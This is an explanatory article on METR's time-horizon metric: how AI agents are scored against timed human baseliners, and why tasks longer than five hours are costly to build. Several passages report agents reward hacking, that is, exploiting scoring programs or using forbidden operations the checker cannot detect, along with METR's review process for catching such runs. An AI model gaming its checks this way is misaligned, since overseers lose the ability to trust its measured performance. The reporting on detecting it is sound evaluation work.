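# Measuring AI Ability on Tasks That Take People More Than Five Hours

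## How is the length of task an AI can do measured?

An AI system's time horizon measures its ability as a length of time. Researchers take a collection of tasks, find out how long a skilled person needs for each (the task's human time), and have the AI attempt them all. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the AI has an estimated 50% chance of success. For example, a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has roughly even odds on a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The 80% time horizon, which is always shorter, is the human time at which the estimated chance of success is 80%.

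The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It grew out of the evaluation work of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. By April 2026 it had about 30 people and was funded mainly by private philanthropy; the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no money, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports.

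*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time horizon. The paper credits the underlying idea to Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed rating an AI by how long a knowledgeable person would need to match it. Time horizons were still part of METR's work in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed the models then available to the public.

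### Why human time

Developers used to compare language models mainly by test scores, but a test becomes less useful for this once models score near its maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the exam appeared in 2020, GPT-4 later reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems already solve its hardest items, because it can no longer show the upper limit of their ability. A harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam, followed in early 2025, and the best model at its release scored 13.4%. But points on one exam can't be converted into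 points on the other, so the two sets of scores can't be combined to track progress on a single scale.

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. This works for tasks from any benchmark, and when AI outgrows the existing tasks, METR can add longer ones and keep the same unit. On this scale, Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2, a 2019 model, at two seconds and OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, at 110 minutes, a 3,300-fold range that no single exam could have covered.

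METR's scale deliberately leaves out how much expertise a task requires, so a time horizon is not meant to reflect how much a system knows. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Daniel Filan objected that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for someone who knows how, yet the equation seems harder. Rein, a METR researcher, replied that plenty of benchmarks already rank questions by how few people can answer them, and that AI systems do very well on those while still failing at errands. He hopes that length comes closer to the number of actions a task requires, and so to the ability to carry something through, though he calls this an open area.

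### The tasks

METR's first task suite, TH1, held 170 tasks from three sources.

SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds. In one, the test-taker picks out the shell script from four files named run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md, which takes a person about three seconds.

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from one minute to 30 hours. One task, which takes people 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another. The programmer has to infer the conversion rules from example files.

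RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplied seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. One problem is to recover as much as possible of the original performance of a neural network whose embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, have been scrambled.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, now known as TH1.1, and kept the method.

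A computer program scores every task, which is one reason nearly all of them involve software. A program can check whether code works more easily than whether a short story is good. Rein adds that the dangers METR worries about involve programming, cybersecurity and AI research, and that AI developers concentrate on the same fields. He accepts that testing AI systems where developers try hardest may overstate what those systems can do in other fields.

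METR is also strict about what counts as one task. A thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour by taking one each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

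Some tasks are very similar. One HCAST family, for example, consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an AI that can make a 3-by-3 puzzle has a better than average chance of making a 5-by-5 one. To keep such families from dominating the result, METR weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n, so a family of four crossword tasks counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

### Timing people

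METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times each attempt. It calls these people baseliners and each timed attempt a baseline. The baseliners have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. On HCAST tasks, METR records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. TH1 uses more than 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR's researchers had to estimate the human time instead.

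Baseliners are skilled in their field but new to the particular project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. Suppose three people finish in 2, 3 and 12 hours. The geometric mean is about 4 hours 10 minutes, while the ordinary average is 5 hours 40 minutes, most of which comes from the slowest person. Completion times tend to differ by ratios, with one person taking three times as long as another, for example, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better than the ordinary average.

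The human time for a task is an average of successful attempts only. Of the 558 human baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues defend leaving out the failures by arguing that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AIs. Some lacked the expertise, while others got bored or made a quick guess because the pay scheme rewarded moving on to the next task. They concede that this choice also introduces a bias. If the people who would have needed longest give up, the average covers only the faster ones and is too short. The problem is worst on the longer tasks, where the success rate of baseliners is often below half. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that the later steps still treat the human time as exactly known.

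For RE-Bench, METR instead fixed the time at eight hours and told people to get the best score they could. An AI succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### Running the AI

A language model by itself only produces text, so METR combines it with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model the task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold using a small, separate set of tasks before testing the agent on the main set.

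An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so METR runs it several times on each task, about eight times in the 2025 paper and six times by 2026. Each run is scored as a success or a failure. If a task's scoring program gives marks on a sliding scale, METR sets a threshold for success, which for HCAST is the same target score that the baseliners aimed at. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent got its score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. One evaluation involves roughly 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks.

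### Fitting the curve

METR now has, for one AI, a list of tasks, each with a human time and a record of successes and failures. Success gets rarer as human time rises, but raggedly: the AI fails some short tasks and solves some long ones. To get a single number out of this METR fits an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to the whole list. Its formula is

log-odds of success = b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

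Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the AI's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Because base-2 logarithms count doublings, the bracket is the number of doublings needed to get from t to H. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds by b. A computer searches for the values of H and b that best fit the record of successes and failures.

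Take an invented system with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and b = 0.6. A one-hour task lies two doublings below the horizon, so the log-odds are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The odds are then e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a 77% chance of success. The same sum for other human times gives:

| Human time | Doublings below the horizon | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 2.4 | 92% |
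| 1 hour | 2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 64 hours | −4 | −2.4 | 8% |

Solving the formula for task length also gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 1.386. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below 4 hours, or about 48 minutes.

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on b. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours, our system would have an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half if b were 1, and under ten minutes if b were 0.3. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. This corresponds to a b between about 0.54 and 0.69, so the value we invented for b is typical.

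METR stops at 80%, although an employer would presumably like 99%, because a 99% horizon is hard to measure. In the example it is a little over one minute, so METR would need a great many very short tasks to locate it. Nearly all of those tasks would also have to be free of faults, because no one can achieve a 99% success rate on a suite in which two tasks in a hundred have broken scoring.

The formula comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and psychological tests. Test designers usually use the theory to estimate a question's difficulty from how test-takers did on it. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people, so an AI's horizon does not depend on which other AIs were tested. This method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026)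 relaxes that assumption.

METR then plots each system's horizon against its release date. In the 2025 paper, the longest 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and this doubling time made the method famous.

### Two misreadings

The resulting chart has been popular with investors and AI researchers, and MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI".

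The hours on the time horizon chart are hours of human work, but they are often mistaken for the AI's running time. The Indian Express comes close to this mistake when it explains the chart in terms of how long agents could work before getting stuck. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they need fewer attempts and look fewer things up. It does not publish exact running times because they vary too much with the setup and the company that hosts the model.

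An AI can fail tasks below its horizon and complete tasks above it, so it is also a mistake to treat the horizon as a strict cutoff. The invented system above fails almost a quarter of its one-hour tasks, and o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes METR's figures, loosely describes the horizon as the longest task the model can complete, but gives the correct method a few lines later.

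An AI's chance of success on an individual task at its horizon can be far from 50%, because tasks of equal length differ a great deal in how hard they are for an AI. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because tasks vary this much, running the same few more often is a poor substitute for having more tasks.

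### Why there must be tasks on both sides of the horizon

The curve can locate the horizon only if the suite contains both tasks the AI mostly solves and tasks it mostly fails. Lee calls this bracketing the AI's ability.

Two more invented systems, again with b = 0.6, have 50% horizons of 32 hours and 128 hours. If each system attempts ten one-hour tasks six times, the formula predicts about three failures in 60 runs for the weaker system and about one for the stronger. This difference is far too small to tell them apart, because a single task with a faulty scoring program would add up to six failures to either total. If the ten tasks are 64 hours long instead, the weaker system should succeed in about 21 of the 60 runs and the stronger in about 39. The fourfold difference in their horizons is therefore clear only on tasks near and above those horizons.

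If an AI solved every task in the suite, the data would set no upper limit on H, because a larger H would always fit slightly better. Software would still output a number in this case, or when the AI solves nearly every task, but that number would depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the AI's results. The 80% horizon stays reliable for longer as AIs improve, because it is several times shorter and the suite can still have plenty of tasks near that length.

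METR first ran into this problem with short tasks. The shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, and GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST and RE-Bench together, so its horizon could have been almost any length well under a minute. METR wrote the SWAA tasks to fill the gap, and GPT-3 got 65% of those right. Tasks that take a few seconds are easy to write and time. Filling the gap at the other end of the scale requires long tasks, which take people more than five hours, and preferably much longer. Even TH1.1 was nearly saturated by February 2026, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Since May 2026, METR has marked any measurement above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

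## Why do so few tests last longer than five hours?

TH1, the suite behind METR's 2025 results, had 14 tasks with a human time of eight hours or more. TH1.1, which replaced it in January 2026, has 31. METR timed people on only a few of them:

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| – with timed attempts by people | 6 | 5 |
| – with an estimated human time | 8 | 26 |

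Only five of these 31 TH1.1 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder. METR says that none takes more than 30. One of the longest is to repair the control software of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows a curved path quickly even when its wheels slip, which Lee says takes about 30 hours.

The lengths of long tasks are also estimated far more often than those of short ones. In TH1, METR's researchers estimated the human time for 8 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more, but for only about 13 of the other 156. In TH1.1, they estimated it for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The five timed tasks may well be the suite's five RE-Bench problems, since METR paid people for at most eight hours on any one task. METR fixed the length of the RE-Bench problems at eight hours in advance. If so, none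 of the 31 lengths came from timing people until they finished the task.

### Why five hours

Five hours was roughly the 50% horizon of the best AI at the end of 2025, not a technical limit. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, at 4 hours 49 minutes on TH1 and 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1. To bracket a horizon that long, METR needs plenty of tasks of 10, 20 and 40 hours, but its suite has few tasks in that range and none at the upper end.

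METR had less use for tasks this long when it published TH1 in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, had a horizon of about an hour, so an eight-hour task was well beyond it. In a note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of its main authors explains that METR mostly writes tasks that AI can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. The team also did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people were both "super expensive". It mainly wanted to measure how fast the horizon grows over the long run, which required only a modest number of tasks spread over a huge range of lengths. By January 2026 the same author was calling the lack of tasks above two hours a problem.

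The shortage had in fact begun lower down. *How to game the METR plot* points out that TH1 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. (*How to game the METR plot* gives this as one reason to infer less from the chart.)

### Recruiting and paying people

METR hired 140 people to do the HCAST tasks and timed their 563 attempts, about four each. Witkin cites these figures from the HCAST paper in *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay in the AI publication Transformer. METR found most of the people it hired through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities.

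METR paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, plus two bonuses based on the average time baseliners spent on the task. Anyone who succeeded got half their hourly rate for each hour of that average, and whoever was fastest got a further full hourly rate for each hour. On a task that averaged four hours, someone on $100 an hour would get $200 extra for succeeding and another $400 for the best time.

For RE-Bench, METR used the same pool of people and broadly the same incentives, but it let them use AI tools, which it had banned on HCAST. Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have made the human scores on RE-Bench too high.

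Nearly all of the 2,529 hours of timed work behind TH1 went into these two sets of tasks, because the SWAA tasks take only seconds and METR's own staff timed them. Of 558 attempts at the two sets, 286 succeeded, so each successful baseline took almost nine hours of work on average, including the time spent on failed attempts. (An appendix to the same paper counts about 460 attempts, which would make the success rate 62% instead of 51%.) By contrast, 236 of the 249 attempts at SWAA tasks succeeded.

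METR had spent more than $150,000 on human baselines by May 2025, according to Thomas Kwa's reply to abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025). That figure leaves out the software for timing people and the bounty METR paid for tasks. Kwa wished METR had baselines for every task but expected it to move on to other methods before it got them. One commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (April 2026) says that researchers also spent several years of combined work on the HCAST and RE-Bench baselines, and the set is still incomplete.

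Longer tasks make recruitment harder as well as more expensive. A person can do an eight-hour task on a free Saturday, but an 80-hour task takes two weeks of full-time work or ten Saturdays, and someone who works only on Saturdays will spend part of each one remembering where they were. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks that take several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs.

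Some tasks also call for rare expertise. One of the hardest in METR's collection involves a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The task is to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A baseliner has to know the published attacks on MD5, pick a suitable one and adapt it. Rein told AXRP that he thought METR had no baseline for this task and was estimating how long it takes.

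AI is now an obstacle to longer tests. METR discards HCAST attempts in which the baseliner used forbidden AI tools, but programmers have become reluctant to work without them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this reluctance in a separate randomized trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers refused to take part, or kept particular pieces of work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. Those developers were doing their ordinary jobs, whereas a baseliner on an 80-hour task would have to work without AI for two weeks on a problem useful only to METR.

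### Attempts that fail

Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's human baseliners as to the AIs. The baseliners had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours on each task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low, and attribute much of the gap to the way METR paid.

The bonuses help explain why, because they can make quitting a long task more profitable than continuing. A baseliner on $100 an hour might be four hours into a task that takes eight on average, and think she has a 10% chance of solving it. If she works four more hours, she earns $400 plus a 10% chance of a $400 bonus, or $440 on average. If she switches to two new two-hour tasks, each with an 80% chance of a $100 bonus, she can expect $560.

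*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR should give these failures more weight. Both people and AIs become less reliable as tasks get longer, so the post compares AIs with people at each length instead of requiring AIs to reach a fixed success rate. On this basis, it estimates that AI will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. But if many people gave up because other tasks paid better, an AI can beat their success rate without being better at the work.

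Failed attempts could still help METR measure the tasks. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken that person more than six hours. Medical researchers use this kind of incomplete information in survival analysis, for example when patients leave a trial before it ends. According to METR's note, applying this method to baselines would increase the measured task lengths. Rein thinks METR would need more people per task to do this well, and people are hardest to get for long tasks.

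For a two-week task, METR would presumably have to change the pay scheme. Someone stuck on the third day could waste seven more working days by continuing, so they would need a large reward for finishing to make staying worthwhile.

### A budget for two-week tasks

Lee calculates that a single baseline of 160 hours, or four working weeks, costs $8,000 in wages at METR's minimum of $50 an hour, if the person succeeds.

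Human baselines for a set of long tasks are expensive. Suppose METR wanted 30 tasks of 80 hours each, with three successful baselines per task, and paid $100 an hour. The successful attempts would take 30 × 3 × 80 = 7,200 hours and cost $720,000. If half of all attempts failed after the full 80 hours, the totals would double to 14,400 hours and $1.44 million.

Failures cost much less if people give up early. If each of the 90 failed attempts stops after eight hours, together they add only $72,000, but METR would learn little about how long the task takes.

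Two other items belong in the budget. METR makes sure that every task is possible by having someone complete it at least once, usually outside the official baselines. And if it kept the HCAST bonuses, each success would earn $4,000 and the fastest person on each task another $8,000. The full bill, with failures at full length, is:

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90 successful attempts | 7,200 | $720,000 |
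| 90 failed attempts | 7,200 | $720,000 |
| One trial of each task | 2,400 | $240,000 |
| Bonuses on the HCAST model | – | $600,000 |
| Total | 16,800 | $2,280,000 |

This is about 15 times the $150,000 that Kwa mentioned, and it buys 30 tasks. It doesn't include writing them.

Still, a couple of million dollars is not an impossible sum. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says METR has the money and asks why it doesn't simply add tasks of between 16 hours and five days. LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that it was working on this, but that long tasks are hard to make and take more than money.

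One likely bottleneck is the supply of people. The budget covers 180 attempts of two weeks each. HCAST's 140 baseliners averaged four attempts each because an attempt lasted a day at most. If each of them agreed to one two-week attempt, METR would still be 40 people short. METR's staff would also have more supervising to do, with 14,400 hours of recordings to check for cheating.

### Writing and checking a task

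A person or AI must be able to do a METR task using only its instructions and files, and perhaps the internet. Real work that meets this condition and takes an hour, such as fixing an isolated bug, is easy to find. Real work that takes two weeks usually involves colleagues, a codebase the worker already knows, or a client who changes the requirements. METR observes in its note that most tasks lasting months require collaboration, and a commenter on the April 2026 post says that most tasks above 16 hours are not fully self-contained. Test designers therefore can't just copy long tasks from working life.

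The scoring program is also harder to write for longer tasks. An hour's work may have a single correct output to compare against, but two weeks' work may produce a large program that could reasonably have taken many forms, and the scorer has to accept the good ones and reject the bad. Task writers can avoid this by prescribing the form of the answer in detail, but then the task tests less judgment. Kwa and colleagues list this among the limitations of their suite. They also say that a single mistake can ruin the whole attempt on only a few of their tasks, partly because timing people on such tasks would cost more. If a baseliner paid $100 an hour made a fatal mistake in the 70th hour of an 80-hour task, METR would have spent $7,000 on a failed attempt.

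Even finished tasks contain faults. When METR revised TH1, a suite it had already used for a published paper, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, almost a third in total. According to METR, the usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring error or an easy way for an AI to get the score without doing the work.

One of the RE-Bench problems shows how hard it is to close every loophole. The AI has to build a language model from a restricted set of mathematical operations, without division or exponentiation. Models sometimes use the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the automatic check can't detect. Kwa and colleagues don't think this meaningfully affected their results. A longer task would tend to give an AI more loopholes to exploit, and reviewers would have more of its work to check.

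Another difficulty is that AI companies train their models on automatically scored tasks, so a model may do better on METR's tasks than on comparable work that no program can score. According to METR's note, to avoid overestimating models' ability at all, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' training tasks, which is hard.

### Keeping tasks secret

If a task or its solution gets into a model's training data, the model may succeed from memory, so METR doesn't publish most of its tasks. Problems and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, with a request not to train on them. Those 34 include all five RE-Bench problems, so at least five of the 31 longest tasks are public.

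A stricter standard counts a task as fully private only if neither a similar problem nor its solution is online. According to figures that Kwa posted in 2025, only 32 of the HCAST tasks in TH1 met this standard. Another 35 had a solution online, and 22 had just the problem. Using an existing problem saves METR work, because writing a good one from scratch is, in Kwa's words, "very expensive". One of the fully private tasks was written by abstractapplic, who notes that METR could hardly have found out if the task's author had reused the idea elsewhere.

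Secrecy also limits how METR can test models. To test an open-source model, it has to find a hosting company that will reliably keep no record of the private tasks. The text of the tasks is secret, but *How to game the METR plot* says that the topic of every task is public, so a company could train its models on similar problems and raise their measured horizon, perhaps without meaning to.

A leak does more damage when there are few tasks. Losing one of TH1.1's 82 tasks under four minutes would hardly matter, but losing one of its five tasks above 16 hours would remove a fifth of the evidence at that length. In the invented budget, METR would then have to spend another $24,000 on wages for three successful baselines of a replacement task.

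### Running the AI on long tasks

METR says that the roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation should take about a day. They take longer because METR has to restart runs when the software that runs the tasks breaks down or a task turns out to need fixing.

Restarting a run after a crash would waste more time if tasks were longer. If an AI works five times as fast as a person, an 80-hour task takes it 16 hours, and a crash near the end wastes most of a day. Six runs on each of 30 such tasks would take 2,880 hours in total. METR can do many runs at once, so the wait need not be long, but people have to check the results. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find runs with possible reward hacks, and staff look for others by hand. Several reviewers then examine those runs. People also have to check that the AI didn't fail just because it reached METR's limit on how much text it could produce.

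### Keeping ahead of AI

AI keeps improving while METR builds long tasks. On TH1.1, the best 50% horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024, or every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023. Suppose a team had begun writing a suite of 80-hour tasks in late 2025, when the best horizon was about five hours, and finished a year later. The best horizon would have reached about 35 hours at the slower rate, or about 85 at the faster rate. At the faster rate, the best AI would already solve half of the new tasks when they were ready, and METR would need longer ones within a few months.

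TH1.1 had an even shorter useful life. All 73 tasks that METR added were existing HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks, so METR didn't have to write a new generation of long tasks. When METR released the suite at the end of January 2026, it said there were already relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do, and by February the suite was nearly saturated.

MirrorCode is a set of long programming tasks that METR built with the research organization Epoch AI. LawrenceC says models seem to have partly saturated it while it was still in development. A commenter in the same discussion expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length, and thinks METR should at some point give up time horizons in their original form. The commenter's suggested alternatives include having AI systems judge how long tasks would take people.

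### The dispute over the baseliners

Witkin thinks METR's measurements of how long people take are too poor to support any conclusion about how fast AI is improving. The 2025 paper used about three successful baselines per task, many of them by the same people, and METR had found most of those people through its own staff. He thinks nobody can infer from this how long software engineers in general would need, let alone people in general. He also objects to paying baseliners by the hour, because they earn more if they take longer.

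METR never set out to time people in general. Rein says that people picked off the street would give useless times because they don't do this kind of work. The objection that the baseliners may not represent software engineers is stronger. Two or three people can easily be unusual, and METR concedes in its note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners.

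But if METR's time estimates were all wrong by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change. If every task takes two-thirds as long as METR believes, every AI's horizon is also two-thirds as long. Random errors in the human times also make little difference to the results, according to the note, because the tasks in the suite differ in length by a factor of about 10,000.

Hourly pay is less of a problem than Witkin suggests, because the bonuses partly offset the incentive to work slowly. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour earns $900 by finishing in three hours with the best time, and $800 by finishing in six. Someone with no hope of the best time does earn more on that task by dawdling, but could earn at least as much per hour on the next one, with the chance of another bonus. Kwa and colleagues had the opposite complaint, that baseliners gave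 up and moved on too readily. Witkin's objection would be stronger for a two-week task, because someone who has taken two weeks off work for a single task has no next task to hurry to.

In the comments at Transformer, one reader argued that the graph should change people's views at least a little, and pointed to a follow-up by METR that found similar trends in fields other than software. Witkin replied that its tests have many of the same faults, since many rely on guessed human times and AI companies train their models hard for all of them. He maintained that the graph shouldn't change anyone's view at all, though he accepted it as decent evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering, which he said nobody doubted.

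Zero seems too low, because the baselines could create a false trend only if their errors grew or shrank steadily with the length of the task, and Witkin doesn't show that they do. The same reader suggested a test in which Witkin would predict how much faster a different group of people would be under different incentives, and METR or someone else would then time them. Witkin said he would consider writing down some predictions. For two-hour tasks, the experiment would cost about $600 per task if three people were each paid $100 an hour.

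Errors that depend on task length are most likely among the long tasks, most of which have no METR baselines. Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if METR's estimates of these tasks' lengths are systematically too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much AI progress sped up in 2025. In May 2025, abstractapplic reconstructed METR's analysis without the estimates, and the forecasts hardly changed. One possible reason, abstractapplic suggested, was that AIs failed most of the estimated tasks whatever length METR gave them. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so their estimated lengths had begun to matter.

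None of METR's baseliners succeeded at abstractapplic's own task, so METR had to base its time estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom abstractapplic had recruited. Both abstractapplic and the tester were paid more if the tester reported more hours. abstractapplic says that they reported honestly but still distrusts the result, since METR's data put the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

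## What does it mean to say that a task takes one person two weeks?

Suppose an online shop that sells only in euros wants to accept dollars and pounds too. A programmer spends 80 hours, or two working weeks, changing how the shop's software stores prices, adds up a basket, charges cards, issues refunds and reports sales to the accountant. If an AI then does the same job, it seems natural to say that it has completed a two-week task.

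The time recorded for a well-prepared ten-minute task is usually easy to interpret, because someone reads the instructions, does the work and stops. Over 80 hours, the programmer might spend days learning the shop's code, or might already know it. She might ask the owner questions, give part of the job to a colleague, or give up in the second week. All of these affect how many hours the task takes, or whether it has a completion time at all.

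### Whose 80 hours?

METR's human times are for people who are skilled but new to the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on one of METR's own code repositories. They took real requests for fixes, recorded how long the code's maintainers needed, and gave the same requests to outside baseliners. The maintainers then graded each result as they would grade a colleague's work, from 0 for a wrong approach to 1 for code they could use as it stood. Four fixes have times for both groups:

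| Fix | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Correction to a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Half of a two-part request (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Comments in ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

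The paper's summary is that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If that ratio held for the shop, a project that takes a newcomer 80 hours would take the shop's own programmer 4.5 to 16 hours. METR would call it a two-week task, but the person most likely to get it would finish in two days at most.

But the extra time in the table varies much less than the ratio. It is between 64 and 93 minutes in all four cases, which suggests that an outsider needs a fixed amount of time to find their way around. If so, the shop's own programmer would save only an hour or two out of 80.

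A second small comparison in the same paper supports the same conclusion. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software faults, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's baseliners tried four of the fixes rated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two fixes rated at one to four hours took them between two and three hours, as estimated.

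An 80-hour project probably falls somewhere between these readings. A small fix requires learning one corner of the code, but the currency change affects most of it, so the newcomer would need far more than an hour to learn the code. Kwa and colleagues note that junior programmers often need weeks at a company before they contribute much. We can't tell from the table how large the gap would be, because none of its fixes took a maintainer more than 20 minutes. A fix outside the table took a maintainer almost four hours, but there is no contractor time to compare it with.

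The choice of worker also affects how capable an AI appears. The researchers gave the fixes to three AI models from 2024, and the results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Adding comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the models never fully succeeded in about 30 runs. The best of the three, o1, had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes, so this failure is surprising if the task is rated at five minutes, but not if it is rated at the contractor's 93. The contractors and the models struggled for different reasons, though. Unfamiliar tools and techniques slowed the contractors, while the models knew these well but had trouble with the larger context of a real code base.

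Newcomers also work at different speeds. ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis and found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With the same spread, our 80-hour project could take a fast newcomer 35 hours and a slow one 184.

### What about the people who give up?

Suppose METR gives the shop project to ten programmers. Four finish, after 60, 70, 90 and 110 hours, and six give up. The geometric mean of the four successful times is 80 hours, so METR would rate this as an 80-hour task, even though most of the programmers never finished it.

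When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the AIs' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If the shop project's length rose by as much, it would be 102 to 118 hours. The effect could well be larger, since people fail more often on long tasks. ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a bias that can't be detected from the public data. In that case the times for short and long tasks come from people of different skill, and even the doubling time could be wrong.

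Averaging completion times over only the successful attempts also hides how often people succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using that success rate as the standard for AI. On the curve fitted to METR's baseliners, people succeed at about 22% of 16-hour tasks, so an AI that succeeded at 30% of them would beat people but fall well short of METR's 50% threshold.

The post therefore defines a different horizon, the task length at which the AI and the human baseliners have the same success rate. The AI succeeds more often than the baseliners on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, but it matched the baseliners at 4.5 hours, where both succeeded a little over a third of the time. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

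This measure can also become infinite. The curves cross because people's success rate falls more slowly with task length than AI's does. If an AI is already ahead on short tasks and its curve is as flat as the human one, the curves never meet and the AI is ahead at every length. According to the post, Claude Opus 4.5's slope roughly matched that of METR's baseliners.

A curve with 50% success at an hour and a half and 22% at 16 hours reaches about 11% at 80 hours. By that standard, an AI that completed one such project in five would outperform people. But a shop that hires a competent contractor for two weeks surely expects more than an 11% chance of getting its currencies. The post's answer is that human time depends on both how much work there is and how hard it is. If we extend METR's trend to 80 hours, the tasks might be more like proving a tricky theorem than doing a long but straightforward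 programming job. In that case, the 11% doesn't apply to the shop.

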